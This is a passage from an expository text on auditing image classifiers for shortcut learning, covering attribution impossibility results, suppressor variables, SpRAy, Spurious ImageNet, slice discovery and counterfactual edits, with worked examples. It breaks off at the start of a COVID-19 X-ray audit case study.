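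*r*(AB given C) = (*r*AB − *r*AC × *r*BC) / √((1 − *r*AC²)(1 − *r*BC²))

Suppose the rankings of A and B correlate at 0.7, those of A and C at 0.6, and those of B and C at 0.5. The partial correlation between A and B, controlling for C, is (0.7 − 0.3) / √(0.64 × 0.75) = 0.58. Much of the similarity between A and B remains after accounting for what both share with C.

Achara and colleagues tried this with Grad-CAM on three tasks in which they had linked the label to sex or gender: blond hair in portraits, pleural effusion in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. In the portraits and X-rays, only 50 of the 10,000 training images went against the link. The partial correlations were between 0.76 and 0.97. As they increased the exceptions to up to 40% of the training images, the correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the portraits.

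A probe would not have shown this. With a ResNet-50 on chest X-rays, a probe predicted sex almost as well from the features of the balanced model (AUC 0.909) as from those of the most biased model (0.924), although the balanced model did much better on its worst group.

This is the strongest evidence so far that maps can help with cues people can't see, but the auditor still has to name the cue and needs labels for it, a balanced comparison model and images that line up with one another. The significance tests probably overstate the certainty, because they shuffle the regions as if they were independent. Neighbouring regions get nearly the same score, because at this image size Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50 produces a grid of only 7 by 7 values, which the software then stretches over hundreds of smaller regions. Two models can also depend on the same region for different reasons, so the researchers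 weakened the suspicious regions in the test images and ran the audited model again. This reduced the gap in its worst-group accuracy, which is more direct evidence than the correlation.

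## Why an attribution score cannot prove that a feature is ignored

The failures described so far came from particular maps, models and cues, but there is also a more general limit. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can do no better than guessing in the worst case. In this paper, a feature is any input that gets its own score, such as a pixel or a region. An auditor who finds almost no attribution on a hospital tag therefore can't conclude that the model ignores the tag.

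### SHAP, completeness and linearity

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which adapts a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for one image and its average output over a set of baseline images.

Let *v*(*S*) be the average output when the features in *S* keep their values from the image and all the others take values from baseline images. SHAP starts with no features, adds them one at a time, and records how much each one changes *v*. The change can depend on the order, so SHAP averages it over all orders. For an X-ray with two features, a tag and the lungs, the tag's score is

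φ(tag) = ½ [*v*(tag) − *v*(none)] + ½ [*v*(tag, lungs) − *v*(lungs)]

Suppose the average output is 1 with neither feature, 3 with the tag, 2 with the lungs and 6 with both. The tag's score is then ½ × 2 + ½ × 4 = 3, and the lungs' score is ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2. An exact calculation requires the average output for every combination of features, and 20 features have over a million combinations, so software usually estimates the scores from a sample.

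The two scores add up to 5, which is also the difference between the full output and the baseline average, 6 − 1. This property is completeness:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ*d* = *f*(*x*) − average of *f* over the baseline

Here *f* is the model, *x* is the image and *d* is the number of features. Integrated Gradients is complete too.

Linearity concerns models that add up a separate function of each feature, *f*(*x*) = *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … In such a model, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Together with completeness, this fixes every score:

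φ*j* = *fj*(*xj*) − average of *fj* over the baseline

### A worked example with one feature

Suppose a model *f* has a single input, which is 0 in the tested image, and the baseline is uniform between −1 and 1. Any complete attribution method must then give that input a score of *f*(0) minus the average of *f* over the baseline.

For *f*(*x*) = *x*, the average is 0, so the score is 0, even though every change in *x* changes the output. A function that is 0 within 0.2 of the origin and 1 everywhere else has an average of 0.8, because 80% of the range lies outside that interval, so its score is −0.8. Yet the output doesn't change when *x* moves less than 0.2 from the origin.

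Two more functions complete the picture:

| Output within 0.2 of the origin | Output elsewhere | Does it respond near 0? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | *x* | Yes | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | No | 0 |
| *x* | 1 | Yes | −0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | No | −0.8 |

Either score is possible whether or not the classifier ignores the feature. A neural network's output can't jump from 0 to 1, but it can rise very steeply, and replacing the jump with a steep rise would change the scores only slightly.

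The last function does depend on *x*, though only further away. For a single feature, the score is exactly the average drop in output when a random baseline value replaces the feature's value. But an auditor usually wants to know the effect of a particular change, which this average doesn't show. The average can also be zero because increases and decreases cancel out, as they do for *f*(*x*) = *x*.

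### The theorem and its proof

Suppose an auditor has some rule for turning attribution scores into a verdict, "responds" or "doesn't respond". The rule's sensitivity is the probability that it gives the right verdict on a model that responds to the feature near *x*. Its specificity is the same probability for a model that doesn't. The theorem takes each figure for whichever model the rule handles worst. For any complete and linear method and any such rule,

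specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Guessing achieves this too. Someone who ignores the model and answers "responds" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3.

The proof works by changing models in places that don't affect the right answer:

1. Take one model that responds to the feature near *x* and one that doesn't.
2. Pick any target score, *a*.
3. Leave each model as it is near *x*, but change its output elsewhere until the score equals *a*. In the one-feature example, let *m* be the average output within 0.2 of the origin. Setting the output everywhere else to *c* = (*f*(0) − 0.2*m* − *a*) / 0.8 gives a score of exactly *a*.
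4. The rule receives the same score for both models, so it answers "responds" with the same probability, *p*, for both. Its sensitivity is at most *p* and its specificity at most 1 − *p*, so the two can't add up to more than 1.

The same construction works for many features on a model that adds up one function per feature, because linearity lets us set each score separately.

The argument requires a class of models that can behave one way near *x* and another way elsewhere, which neural networks can easily do. It also requires baseline values outside the neighbourhood of *x*, because if every baseline image were almost identical to *x*, changing the model elsewhere would not affect the score.

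### How much this matters for trained networks

The theorem only rules out a guarantee that holds for every model, and training might never produce models as contrived as those in the proof, so it doesn't show how well attribution detects a typical shortcut. The choice of features also matters. Removing a tag that covers 2% of a 224-by-224 image changes about 1,000 pixels at once, while changing one pixel usually has very little effect. Scores for whole regions can work better than scores for single pixels, and SHAP was very good at finding a planted tag in the chest X-ray study by Sun and colleagues.

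The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients because they aren't complete. The gradient at 0 is 1 for both functions in the table that respond there and 0 for both that don't, regardless of how the functions behave further away. The gradient is therefore reliable for very small changes. But removing a tag is a large change, and the gradient can be zero even for a tag that adds a lot to the score, as in the earlier example of a tag at full brightness.

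### A score of zero on every image

Researchers often average the absolute SHAP values over a whole dataset and discard the features with low averages. This can also discard a feature that the model uses, although it seems safer than relying on a single image. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, constructed a function that clearly depends on a feature whose SHAP value is 0 at every point in the data.

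A smaller invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose half of a hospital's X-rays have both a tag and a dark border, and the other half have neither. A model gives these outputs:

| | No border | Border |
|---|---|---|
| No tag | 0 | 2 |
| Tag | 1 | 1 |

Only the top-left and bottom-right combinations occur in the data, so *v*(none) is 0.5. For an image with both cues, *v*(tag) averages the bottom row and gives 1, while *v*(border) averages the right-hand column and gives 1.5. The tag's score is

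½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1.5) = 0

The tag's SHAP value is also 0 for images with neither cue. Yet adding a tag to one of these images raises the model's output from 0 to 1, and removing the tag from an image that also has a border raises the output from 1 to 2. SHAP uses the model's outputs for combinations of cues that never occur in the data, and here those outputs make the tag's effects cancel out.

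As a remedy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each feature's values separately across the dataset before calculating SHAP. In the example, this makes all four combinations equally common, and the tag's score is 0.25 or −0.25 in each. They proved that a small average absolute score on the shuffled data does justify discarding the feature. This result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, which concerns the scores for a single input.

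Shuffling individual pixels would turn photographs into noise, so an auditor of an image classifier would have to shuffle cues instead, creating images with a tag but no border and images with a border but no tag. She could then compare the model's outputs on these images directly and wouldn't need SHAP.

Correlated cues also make attribution rankings unstable, because two networks trained on the same data may rely on different cues. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that retraining with a different random seed changed the top SHAP feature in 68% of 77 public datasets. A ranking may therefore not hold after the model is retrained.

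### Querying the model repeatedly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out:

1. Define the behaviour, for example "the probability of pneumonia changes by more than 0.05".
2. Specify which features may change, and by how much.
3. Draw random inputs from that range and run the model on each.
4. Check whether the outputs fit the definition.

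The result depends only on how the model behaves within the chosen range, not on any attribution method. However, the computation required grows exponentially with the number of features.

The number of queries needed grows quickly with the number of features because the output may respond only in a small part of the input range. Suppose the output changes only when every feature is in the upper half of its range. With one feature, half of all random inputs would reveal this. With ten, only one in 1,024 would, and it would take about 3,100 queries to have a 95% chance of hitting one. With 20 features it would take about 3.1 million, and a photograph has so many pixels that covering them all this way is impossible.

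An audit for shortcuts needs far fewer queries because it treats a cue as one feature. A tag is either present or absent, so the paired test with 500 hand X-rays needed only 1,500 runs, one for each original, tagged copy and copy with a blank patch. Five cues have 32 combinations, which is still manageable if the auditor can edit the images cleanly. The result covers only the changes the auditor tried, so a model that passes with a tag in the top corner might still respond to one at the bottom.

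### High attribution without a shortcut

A high score can mislead as well, because a model may have a good reason to use a feature that is unrelated to the label. The simplest case comes from Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, and a photograph of a skin lesion can illustrate it. Let *z* be 1 for a malignant lesion and −1 for a benign one, and suppose malignant lesions are darker. The exposure of the photograph, η, also affects how dark everything looks, and has nothing to do with the diagnosis. The model has two inputs:

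- darkness of the lesion: *x*₁ = *z* + η
- darkness of the surrounding skin: *x*₂ = η

The best model subtracts one from the other, *x*₁ − *x*₂ = *z* + η − η = *z*, and is always right.

Lundberg and Lee give a short formula for SHAP in a linear model when one treats the features as independent. Each feature's score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. If both averages are 0, the scores are:

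| Photograph | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Output | Score of lesion | Score of skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, normal exposure | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Malignant, dark (η = 3) | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| Benign, dark (η = 3) | 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −3 |

In the last row, the surrounding skin gets 60% of the absolute attribution. The skin by itself contains no information about the diagnosis, so a classifier trained with the lesion hidden would have an AUC of 0.5. An auditor who saw the 60% might still suspect a background shortcut.

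Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) suggests that lighting, weather and objects that partly cover the target could all be suppressors in images. In its medical example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, yet a model needs the patient's age to judge whether a reading is unusually high. A large weight on age, or on a protected attribute such as race, may therefore mean that the model is removing that attribute's influence from another feature.

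Looking only at the highest-ranked features doesn't help. If the noise in the two features has correlation *c* and standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂, the best linear model has weights in the ratio

*w*₂ / *w*₁ = −*c* × *s*₁ / *s*₂

With *c* = 0.9 and *s*₁ three times as large as *s*₂, the suppressor's weight is 2.7 times that of the informative feature. Wilming and colleagues derived the scores that common methods would give in this setting. They found that gradients, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and LIME (which fits a simple model around one prediction) all assign importance to the suppressor.

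Editing the image doesn't settle whether the model relies on a feature either. Haufe and colleagues point out that removing a suppressor lowers accuracy, so a test that deletes highly rated features would seem to confirm its importance. In the skin example, darkening only the surrounding skin by 1 lowers the output by 1, so the model relies on the skin in the sense that its output changes when only the skin changes. But darkening the whole photograph raises both inputs equally and leaves the output unchanged.

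To tell a suppressor from a shortcut, she has to look at how the cue relates to the label. If counts in the training data show no association between them, the model can't have learned to use the cue alone as a sign of the class. She can also check with a controlled test set. The model in the example is right for every combination of diagnosis and exposure, whereas one that had learned to call dark photographs malignant would fail on dark photographs of benign lesions. A suppressor can still cause errors if conditions change. If a clinic surrounded each lesion with a dark cloth, for instance, *x*₂ would no longer measure the exposure, and subtracting it would make the predictions worse.

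Some attribution methods do give suppressors a score of zero. One of them, Pattern, scores a feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the example, the output equals *z*, so the lesion scores 1 and the skin scores 0. Haufe and colleagues favour such methods, and researchers have extended them to non-linear models. But in an audit of reliance, Pattern can give a high score to a feature the model ignores. A hospital tag that is common on malignant images would covary with the output and score high even if the model gave it no weight. Linear probes have the same weakness. One probe wrongly indicated reliance on a microscope lens that the classifier had never learned to associate with melanoma.

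It is less clear how often suppression explains high attribution in practice. *Feature salience* tested this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. The researchers trained some networks on images with a translucent watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, some on images with the watermark on half of each class, and some on images without it. In the half-and-half set, the watermark did not predict the class but could act as a suppressor, since a network might use it to work out what the animal underneath looked like.

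With all five attribution methods, the watermark received less attribution from the half-and-half networks than from networks trained without it. If suppression were the main cause, it should have received more. Pixels in the watermarked area got about twice the average attribution under all three kinds of training, which suggests that the main cause was the watermark's visibility. The half-and-half networks had apparently learned to handle the watermark, since their AUC on half-and-half test images was 0.886, compared with 0.871 for networks trained without it. That difference is small, though, so the experiment may be weak evidence about models that depend heavily on a suppressor.

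## Searching for shortcuts nobody has named

Controlled test sets, conflict images and edits can only test cues that someone already suspects, so researchers have developed ways to search for others. They group images by their attribution maps or internal features, look for patterns in the model's errors, or alter images until the output changes. All these methods produce pictures, and a person still has to work out what the pictures have in common and decide, based on the task, whether the model was supposed to use it.

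### Clustering attribution maps

A single attribution map may look sensible if the image doesn't contain the shortcut. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares maps across a whole dataset. Their best-known example is a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. Maps that highlight the same corner resemble each other however the horses are standing, so a clustering algorithm can group them.

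Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe the procedure:

1. Compute a map for every image. SpRAy normally uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the neurons in each layer according to their contributions.
2. Shrink the maps, which saves time and can make the result more robust.
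3. Calculate how similar each pair of maps is, using exp(−*d*²/2σ²), where *d* is the distance between the maps and σ sets how fast similarity falls. With σ = 1, a distance of 1 gives 0.61 and a distance of 3 gives 0.01. Keep only the links between near neighbours.
4. Put the similarities in a matrix *S* and their row totals in a diagonal matrix *D*, and calculate *L* = *I* − *D*⁻¹*S*. The eigenvectors of *L* with the smallest eigenvalues give each map a short list of coordinates, and maps with strong links get similar coordinates.
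5. Cluster the maps by these coordinates, or plot them in two dimensions.
6. Look at the images in each cluster and decide what they share.

In a simple demonstration, Delzer and Bender coloured half of the handwritten zeros in a dataset red and left all the other digits white. SpRAy split the zeros into two clusters, one that the network classified by colour and one that it classified by shape.

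SpRAy can also cluster attributions to the neurons of a deeper layer instead of to pixels. This may separate cues that overlap in the picture, such as a texture and a colour cast.

### How SpRAy did with harder cues

Delzer and Bender then tested whether SpRAy could label each image by its cue, because many methods for correcting a model need such labels. They used small datasets with strong spurious correlations, most of which had 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the "symmetric" versions, each class had 490 images with the usual value of the cue and 10 with the other value. In the "asymmetric" versions, only one class had this imbalance, and the other had 250 images with each value.

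The table shows how many images SpRAy assigned to the rare groups, each of which really had ten members, and how many of those assignments were correct:

| Task and cue | Version | Assigned to rare groups | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | Symmetric | 10 and 11 | 100% and 82% |
| Same | Asymmetric | 9 | 100% |
| Smiling; opacity of a watermark | Symmetric | 30 and 12 | 20% and 58% |
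| Same | Asymmetric | no usable labels | – |
| Blond hair; gender | Both | no usable labels | – |
| Cancer in tissue; colour cast from the hospital | Symmetric | 11 in one class, no usable labels in the other | 73% |
| Same | Asymmetric | 11 | 82% |

SpRAy was nearly perfect when the cue was background brightness but failed completely when it was gender. When the cue was the watermark, one supposed group of 30 images contained six of the ten that belonged there and 24 that didn't.

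These results probably overstate how well SpRAy works as a search tool. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so Delzer and Bender outlined the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots after trying many settings. They knew which cue they were looking for and doubt that someone who didn't could have found the same clusters. An intermediate layer worked better for background brightness, while deeper layers usually worked better for the other cues. Maps that looked convincing to a person did not reliably give good clusters.

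Delzer and Bender suggest that the rare groups were too small to show a consistent pattern, but this can't be the only reason, because the colour cast was hard to separate even with plenty of examples. In the asymmetric tissue dataset, one class had 250 images from each hospital, and SpRAy's labels for that class were only 71% and 65% correct, where guessing would give about 50%.

SpRAy also found cues that the researchers had not planned. It grouped together tissue images with a black bar across part of the picture, all of which were in the healthy class. It often grouped portraits by background colour instead of gender. These clusters did not help label the intended cue, but they would be useful to an auditor with no particular cue in mind. Delzer and Bender did not test whether the networks relied on the bar or the background, so both are only possible shortcuts. Pasting the bar into images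 of cancerous tissue would directly test whether the networks rely on it.

### Why two images per group are not enough

Too few images from the rare groups also make a shortcut hard to measure once found. Each rare group had only two images in the validation set. If a model gets both right, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy in that group runs from 34% to 100%. Getting one of these images wrong lowers the average accuracy across the four groups by 12.5 points.

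Delzer and Bender used that average to choose settings for methods that correct a model. If one of the rare groups has only two images, and 20 candidate models each have a true accuracy of 50% in that group, about five of them will get both images right by luck and look perfect.

Their results include real examples of this problem. For one method on the blond-hair task, a correction in the first layer did best on the validation images, but a correction in the sixth gave the best test accuracy. For another method on the watermark task, average group accuracy on the test set was 68.7% with the true cue labels and 57.0% with SpRAy's. The main problem was choosing the model rather than correcting it. One of the top 20 candidates trained with SpRAy's labels would have done about as well as the best model with true labels, but selection on the validation set missed it.

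### Finding cues in the features of a class

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes using a network's internal features. They relied on principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. They treated each class separately:

1. Take the last layer of features for every training image in the class, and multiply each feature by its weight in the class score.
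2. Find the principal components of these products. The class score is then a constant plus one contribution from each component: score = constant + α₁ + α₂ + …
3. For each of the 128 components with the most variation, start with a plain grey image and change it, within a limit, to make that component's contribution as large as possible. Keep the ten components whose images the network most confidently assigns to the class.
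4. Show a person the generated image, the five training images with the largest contributions from that component, and Grad-CAM maps for all six.

The person marks the component as spurious if the generated image mainly shows something other than the class object, the training images consistently contain the same thing, and the maps mostly highlight areas outside the object. For one "hummingbird" component, the generated image showed a bird feeder and no bird. Feeders were clearly visible in 15% of the hummingbird training photographs.

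The generated image helps distinguish a cue that accompanies the object from one that can produce the answer by itself. Neuhaus and colleagues had to use an adversarially trained network to get recognisable images, because the same procedure produces meaningless noise with an ordinary network.

Labelling took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. One researcher marked 337 components as spurious and a second rejected 15 of them, which left 322 spurious cues in 233 classes. The second researcher checked only the components the first had marked, so the procedure removed false alarms but gave no estimate of how many cues the first had missed.

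A search can find many shortcuts and still miss some. An earlier search of ImageNet, which used single neurons and looser criteria, found 630 spurious cues in 357 classes. It missed the hummingbird feeder because the five most important neurons for the hummingbird class all responded to similar photographs. Principal components are at right angles, so they tend to pick out more varied groups of images.

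#### Testing the cues without the objects

To find out whether the cues mattered, Neuhaus and colleagues ranked nine million photographs from another collection by each component's contribution. They then picked photographs that contained the cue but not the object. The resulting dataset, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 photographs for each of 100 cues.

Neuhaus and colleagues measured how much a model depends on a cue by comparing these photographs with real test photographs of the class. They used the AUC, which here is the probability that the model rates the class as more likely in a random photograph of the real object than in a random photograph of the cue alone. A model that ignores the cue should score close to 1. They call this measure the "spurious score", although a higher value means less dependence on the cue. It is different from the share of images that switch class when someone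 adds a cue.

| Network | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Larger ImageNet, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | Larger ImageNet, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 |

Cues found with one network also affected the others, which suggests that they come from the dataset rather than from that network. Pretraining on the larger version of ImageNet, which has about 21,000 classes, reduced reliance on these cues. Bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus have their own classes there, so networks are trained to tell them apart from hummingbirds, flagpoles and koalas.

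The adversarially trained network's low score calls for some caution. The dataset includes only photographs that at least two of four networks misclassified, and this network was one of the four. But a similar network that had no part in the selection scored 0.651, so the selection probably isn't the main reason. The AUC also falls when a network is unsure about real hummingbirds, which may partly explain this network's low score, since its accuracy is only 57.4%.

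Another difficulty is that none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes is correct for a photograph of a feeder. The network has to output one of them, and "hummingbird" isn't an absurd choice. Photographs of bees on a feeder are better evidence of a shortcut, because "bee" is one of the classes and four networks still output "hummingbird".

Neuhaus and colleagues also removed the positive contributions of the marked components from the class scores. This raised the adversarially trained network's average AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by only 0.6 points. These results are good evidence that the components carry the spurious cues.

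An ordinary test would not have revealed the feeder shortcut, because ImageNet's feeders appear only in hummingbird pictures. It might have revealed another shortcut, where networks label fountains as fireboats because pictures of both contain jets of water.

### Looking for patterns in the errors

Slice discovery starts with the model's mistakes. A slice is a group of images that have something in common and on which the model does unusually badly. Domino, which Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for slices with the help of a vision-language model such as CLIP:

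1. Convert every test image into a list of features with the vision-language model.
2. Cluster the images by these features, their true labels and the audited model's predictions, so that each cluster contains similar images with similar errors.
3. Compare each cluster with a list of phrases in the same feature space, and suggest the closest phrases as descriptions.

Suppose the suggested phrase for a cluster of misclassified waterbirds is "a bird in a forest". The auditor now has a cue to test, but the phrase is only a guess about what the images share. The birds might also be small, badly lit or partly hidden by branches, and any of these could have caused the errors. To find out whether the forest caused them, she would have to put the same birds on different backgrounds.

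Some slices have high error rates only by chance. If a model misclassifies 10% of all images and someone divides 1,000 images into 50 groups of 20 at random, about two groups will have an error rate of 25% or more. An algorithm that uses the errors to form the groups will find more of these. The auditor should therefore measure a slice's error rate on new images, as with worst-group accuracy.

Even a real slice doesn't identify a shortcut, because the errors could come from one cue, from several, or from a lack of evidence for the right answer (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*).

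The method also needs enough errors. One of Delzer and Bender's tissue classifiers scored 99% on its 200 validation images but 55.3%, close to guessing, on a balanced test set, where hospital and diagnosis were no longer correlated. Its per-group accuracy shows that its only two validation errors were the two images in one of the rare groups, which are too few for any clustering method to find a pattern.

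### Altering an image until the output changes

Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, search with edited images. The tester doesn't choose which cue to edit. The audited classifier's own gradient determines the change:

1. Use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a list of numbers and then rebuilds it, to encode the image.
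2. Change the numbers in the direction that lowers the audited classifier's output. Stop when the output has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise again.
3. Rebuild the image from the changed numbers.
4. Run other classifiers, such as ones for hair colour or eyebrows, on the rebuilt images from before and after the change.

The measure is

relative change = change in the other classifier's output / change in the audited classifier's output

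A value of 1 means both outputs fell by the same amount, 0 means the other classifier's output didn't change, and a negative value means it rose. If a smile classifier's output falls from 0.9 to 0.3 while an eyebrow classifier's falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the relative change is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

The method can separate the cues that a classifier uses from those that merely correlate with its label. In a set of portraits, being male and having a big nose were strongly correlated in both the labels and the predictions, but the relative change was low. The relative change was high for a pointy nose and smiling, which were only weakly correlated, so someone looking only at label correlations would have picked the wrong pair.

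To test the method on a planted cue, Cohen and colleagues added 0.3 times the output of an eyebrow classifier to that of a smile classifier. For one portrait, the relative change for eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97, and the eyebrows in the edited image visibly changed. This was an easy test because the researchers detected the cue with the same classifier they had built into the audited model. A network that had learned about eyebrows from its training images might respond to different details.

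The results on Waterbirds come from trained networks. Just Train Twice (JTT) is another method for reducing reliance on shortcuts. It trains a second model, giving more weight to the training images that the first model got wrong.

| Training | Relative change, water classifier | Relative change, land classifier | AUC when bird and background disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.35 | −0.36 | 0.69 |
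| Group DRO | 0.25 | −0.22 | 0.92 |
| JTT | 0.42 | −0.43 | 0.65 |

Models with larger relative changes did worse when the background was misleading, as expected if the measure tracks reliance. But the group DRO model still had a relative change of 0.25, even though its AUC was high. Without a comparison model known to ignore the background, it isn't clear how much of the 0.25 is reliance and how much is a side effect of the editing. Cohen and colleagues say their autoencoder had trouble altering features in these pictures.

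A person can also notice changes in the edited images that none of the other classifiers measures. In one picture of a mallard, the edit for the group DRO model made the bird's nostril smaller. The researchers suggest that the model may associate large nostrils with waterbirds, since some seabirds have an enlarged salt gland at the base of the beak. A single picture is weak evidence, but the auditor could test the idea by editing nostrils in other photographs.

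The other classifiers can mislead if they have shortcuts of their own. Suppose a cow classifier and a chicken classifier both lower their outputs when they detect a beach. Editing the beach changes both outputs, so the auditor may think the cow classifier uses chickens. If a "beach" classifier actually detects the absence of cows, it won't respond to an edited beach. Cohen and colleagues recommend using several classifiers for the same attribute, trained on different datasets. The search can also miss a cue that the autoencoder can't alter.

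### Tracing a mistake to the training images

Training feature attribution, the method that found the red square on the training images of sheep, can start from any unexplained mistake. The auditor finds the training images that most increase the error on the misclassified image, maps their influential regions, and checks whether the same object keeps appearing. Bacha and George tested whether such maps highlight the right pixels. They kept the highest-scoring 10% of a training image's pixels, replaced the rest with the dataset average, and trained the network on this image for one step. Across 1,000 pairs of images, the error on the test image fell by an average of 0.156, compared with 0.083 when they kept a random 10%.

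They also trained networks to recognise dogs, ships and cars, and added a coloured patch to between 0 and 100% of the training dogs. As this percentage rose, the networks soon began to label ships with the patch as dogs, but they continued to recognise dogs without the patch until almost all the training dogs had one. Adding the patch to another class therefore revealed the shortcut at a much lower percentage than removing it from dogs did. As the patch became more common, a growing share of the most influential pixels fell inside it.

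In this experiment, the test images of ships had the patch too, so the maps only had to highlight a cue already in the picture. The sheep example is closer to a real search, because the test image didn't contain the square.

The training images can also suggest an ordinary mistake rather than a shortcut. When a network labelled another sheep as a dog, the most harmful training images were a dalmatian that looked like the sheep and a picture with both a dog and a sheep. The network had apparently confused two similar animals, and nothing in the maps suggested a shortcut.

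### Locating a shortcut when the attribute is known

Achara and colleagues developed their 2026 method from OSCAR, which compares the maps of an audited model, an attribute model and a balanced comparison model. OSCAR produces one ranking per model for the whole dataset, which can hide a cue that appears in different places in different images. The new method makes the comparison for each image and then groups the results:

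1. Divide the three maps of an image into the same grid of squares and rank the squares in each map.
2. As in OSCAR, calculate the partial correlation between the audited model's ranks and the attribute model's, controlling for the comparison model's.
3. Calculate how much each square adds to this correlation. The positive amounts form a "shortcut map". Exchange the roles of the attribute model and the comparison model to get a "task map".
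4. Group images whose shortcut and task maps have similar patterns.

One group for a blond-hair classifier shows what an auditor might learn. Of the ten images that fitted it best, nine showed men, eight showed people with blond hair, and the classifier got nine wrong. Its error rate on all test images was about 13%. This group is not typical, because Achara and colleagues displayed the groups with the highest error rates. In a fairer test, they formed the groups on half of the test images and used them to pick the 20% of the other half that the classifier seemed most likely to get wrong. On every dataset, these images accounted for substantially more than 20% of the errors in that half.

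The evidence that the shortcut maps mark the right places is weaker. If a region contained only the shortcut, hiding it should reduce the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups. The table shows how that gap changed, in percentage points, when the researchers hid one eighth of each image:

| Images and network | Gap before | "Shortcut" regions hidden | Random regions hidden | "Task" regions hidden |
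|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 24.2 | +1.7 | +35.1 | +58.8 |
| Chest X-rays, ResNet-50 | 41.4 | −5.9 | −5.7 | +5.4 |
| Chest X-rays, vision transformer | 36.9 | −7.3 | +23.2 | +21.4 |
| Tissue images, ResNet-50 | 39.8 | +9.7 | +1.9 | +14.6 |

On chest X-rays, the vision transformer gave the expected result, but for the ResNet-50, hiding random regions reduced the gap as much as hiding the shortcut regions. Hiding the shortcut regions reduced the gap in only three of the ten combinations of dataset and network. Cues such as staining or scanner quality are spread over the whole image, so there may be no region to hide. A square can also score highly because both models ranked it unexpectedly low, so the shortcut map may highlight places that neither model uses much.

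Before this method can start, someone has to name the attribute, label it and train a model to predict it, so the method can locate only shortcuts that someone already suspects. Achara and colleagues propose running slice discovery first to find attributes worth testing.

### When the search finds nothing

How reassuring an empty result is depends on how often the search would have found a shortcut if there had been one. Let *p* be the auditor's estimate, before the search, of the probability that the model has a shortcut, and let *s* be the probability that the search finds it. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability of a shortcut after an empty result is

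*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *p*]

If *p* is 50% and a search finds nothing, the probability of a shortcut falls to 9% if the search detects nine shortcuts in ten, but only to 33% if it detects half. Delzer and Bender got usable SpRAy labels for four of their eight artificially biased datasets, even though they knew the cues. Labelling a cue is harder than noticing it, so this is not a direct estimate of *s*, but it gives little reason to assume that *s* is near 90%.

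The auditor can estimate *s* for her search by training several copies of the model with planted cues and several without. A colleague who doesn't know which copies are which then searches them all. The share of planted cues the colleague finds is the estimate of *s*. Any cues the colleague reports in the other copies may be false alarms and need checking. The estimate applies only to cues like the planted ones, since a colleague who finds every hospital tag may still miss a colour cast.

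Some shortcuts are hard to find because of the images rather than the method. If every melanoma photograph has the same faint tint, the tint barely varies within the class, so it won't stand out as a principal component. The attribution maps may form a single cluster, and if the test images have the same tint, the model makes no errors for slice discovery to group. Altering images could still reveal the tint if the autoencoder can change it. Otherwise, the auditor needs photographs from a clinic whose melanoma images don't have the tint.

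## Combining the results and reporting them

Each check leaves some explanations open, so an auditor needs several to explain why a model succeeds or fails. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) combined an external test, attribution maps, generated images and hand-made edits in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, an audit of networks that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays.

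### An audit of COVID-19 detectors

Several teams had reported high accuracy on this task in 2020. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way, using two datasets:

| Dataset | X-rays with COVID-19 | X-rays without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| I | 408, from figures in papers and from websites | 112,120, from the NIH |
| II | 1,596, from several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain | 96,270, from one hospital in Valencia |

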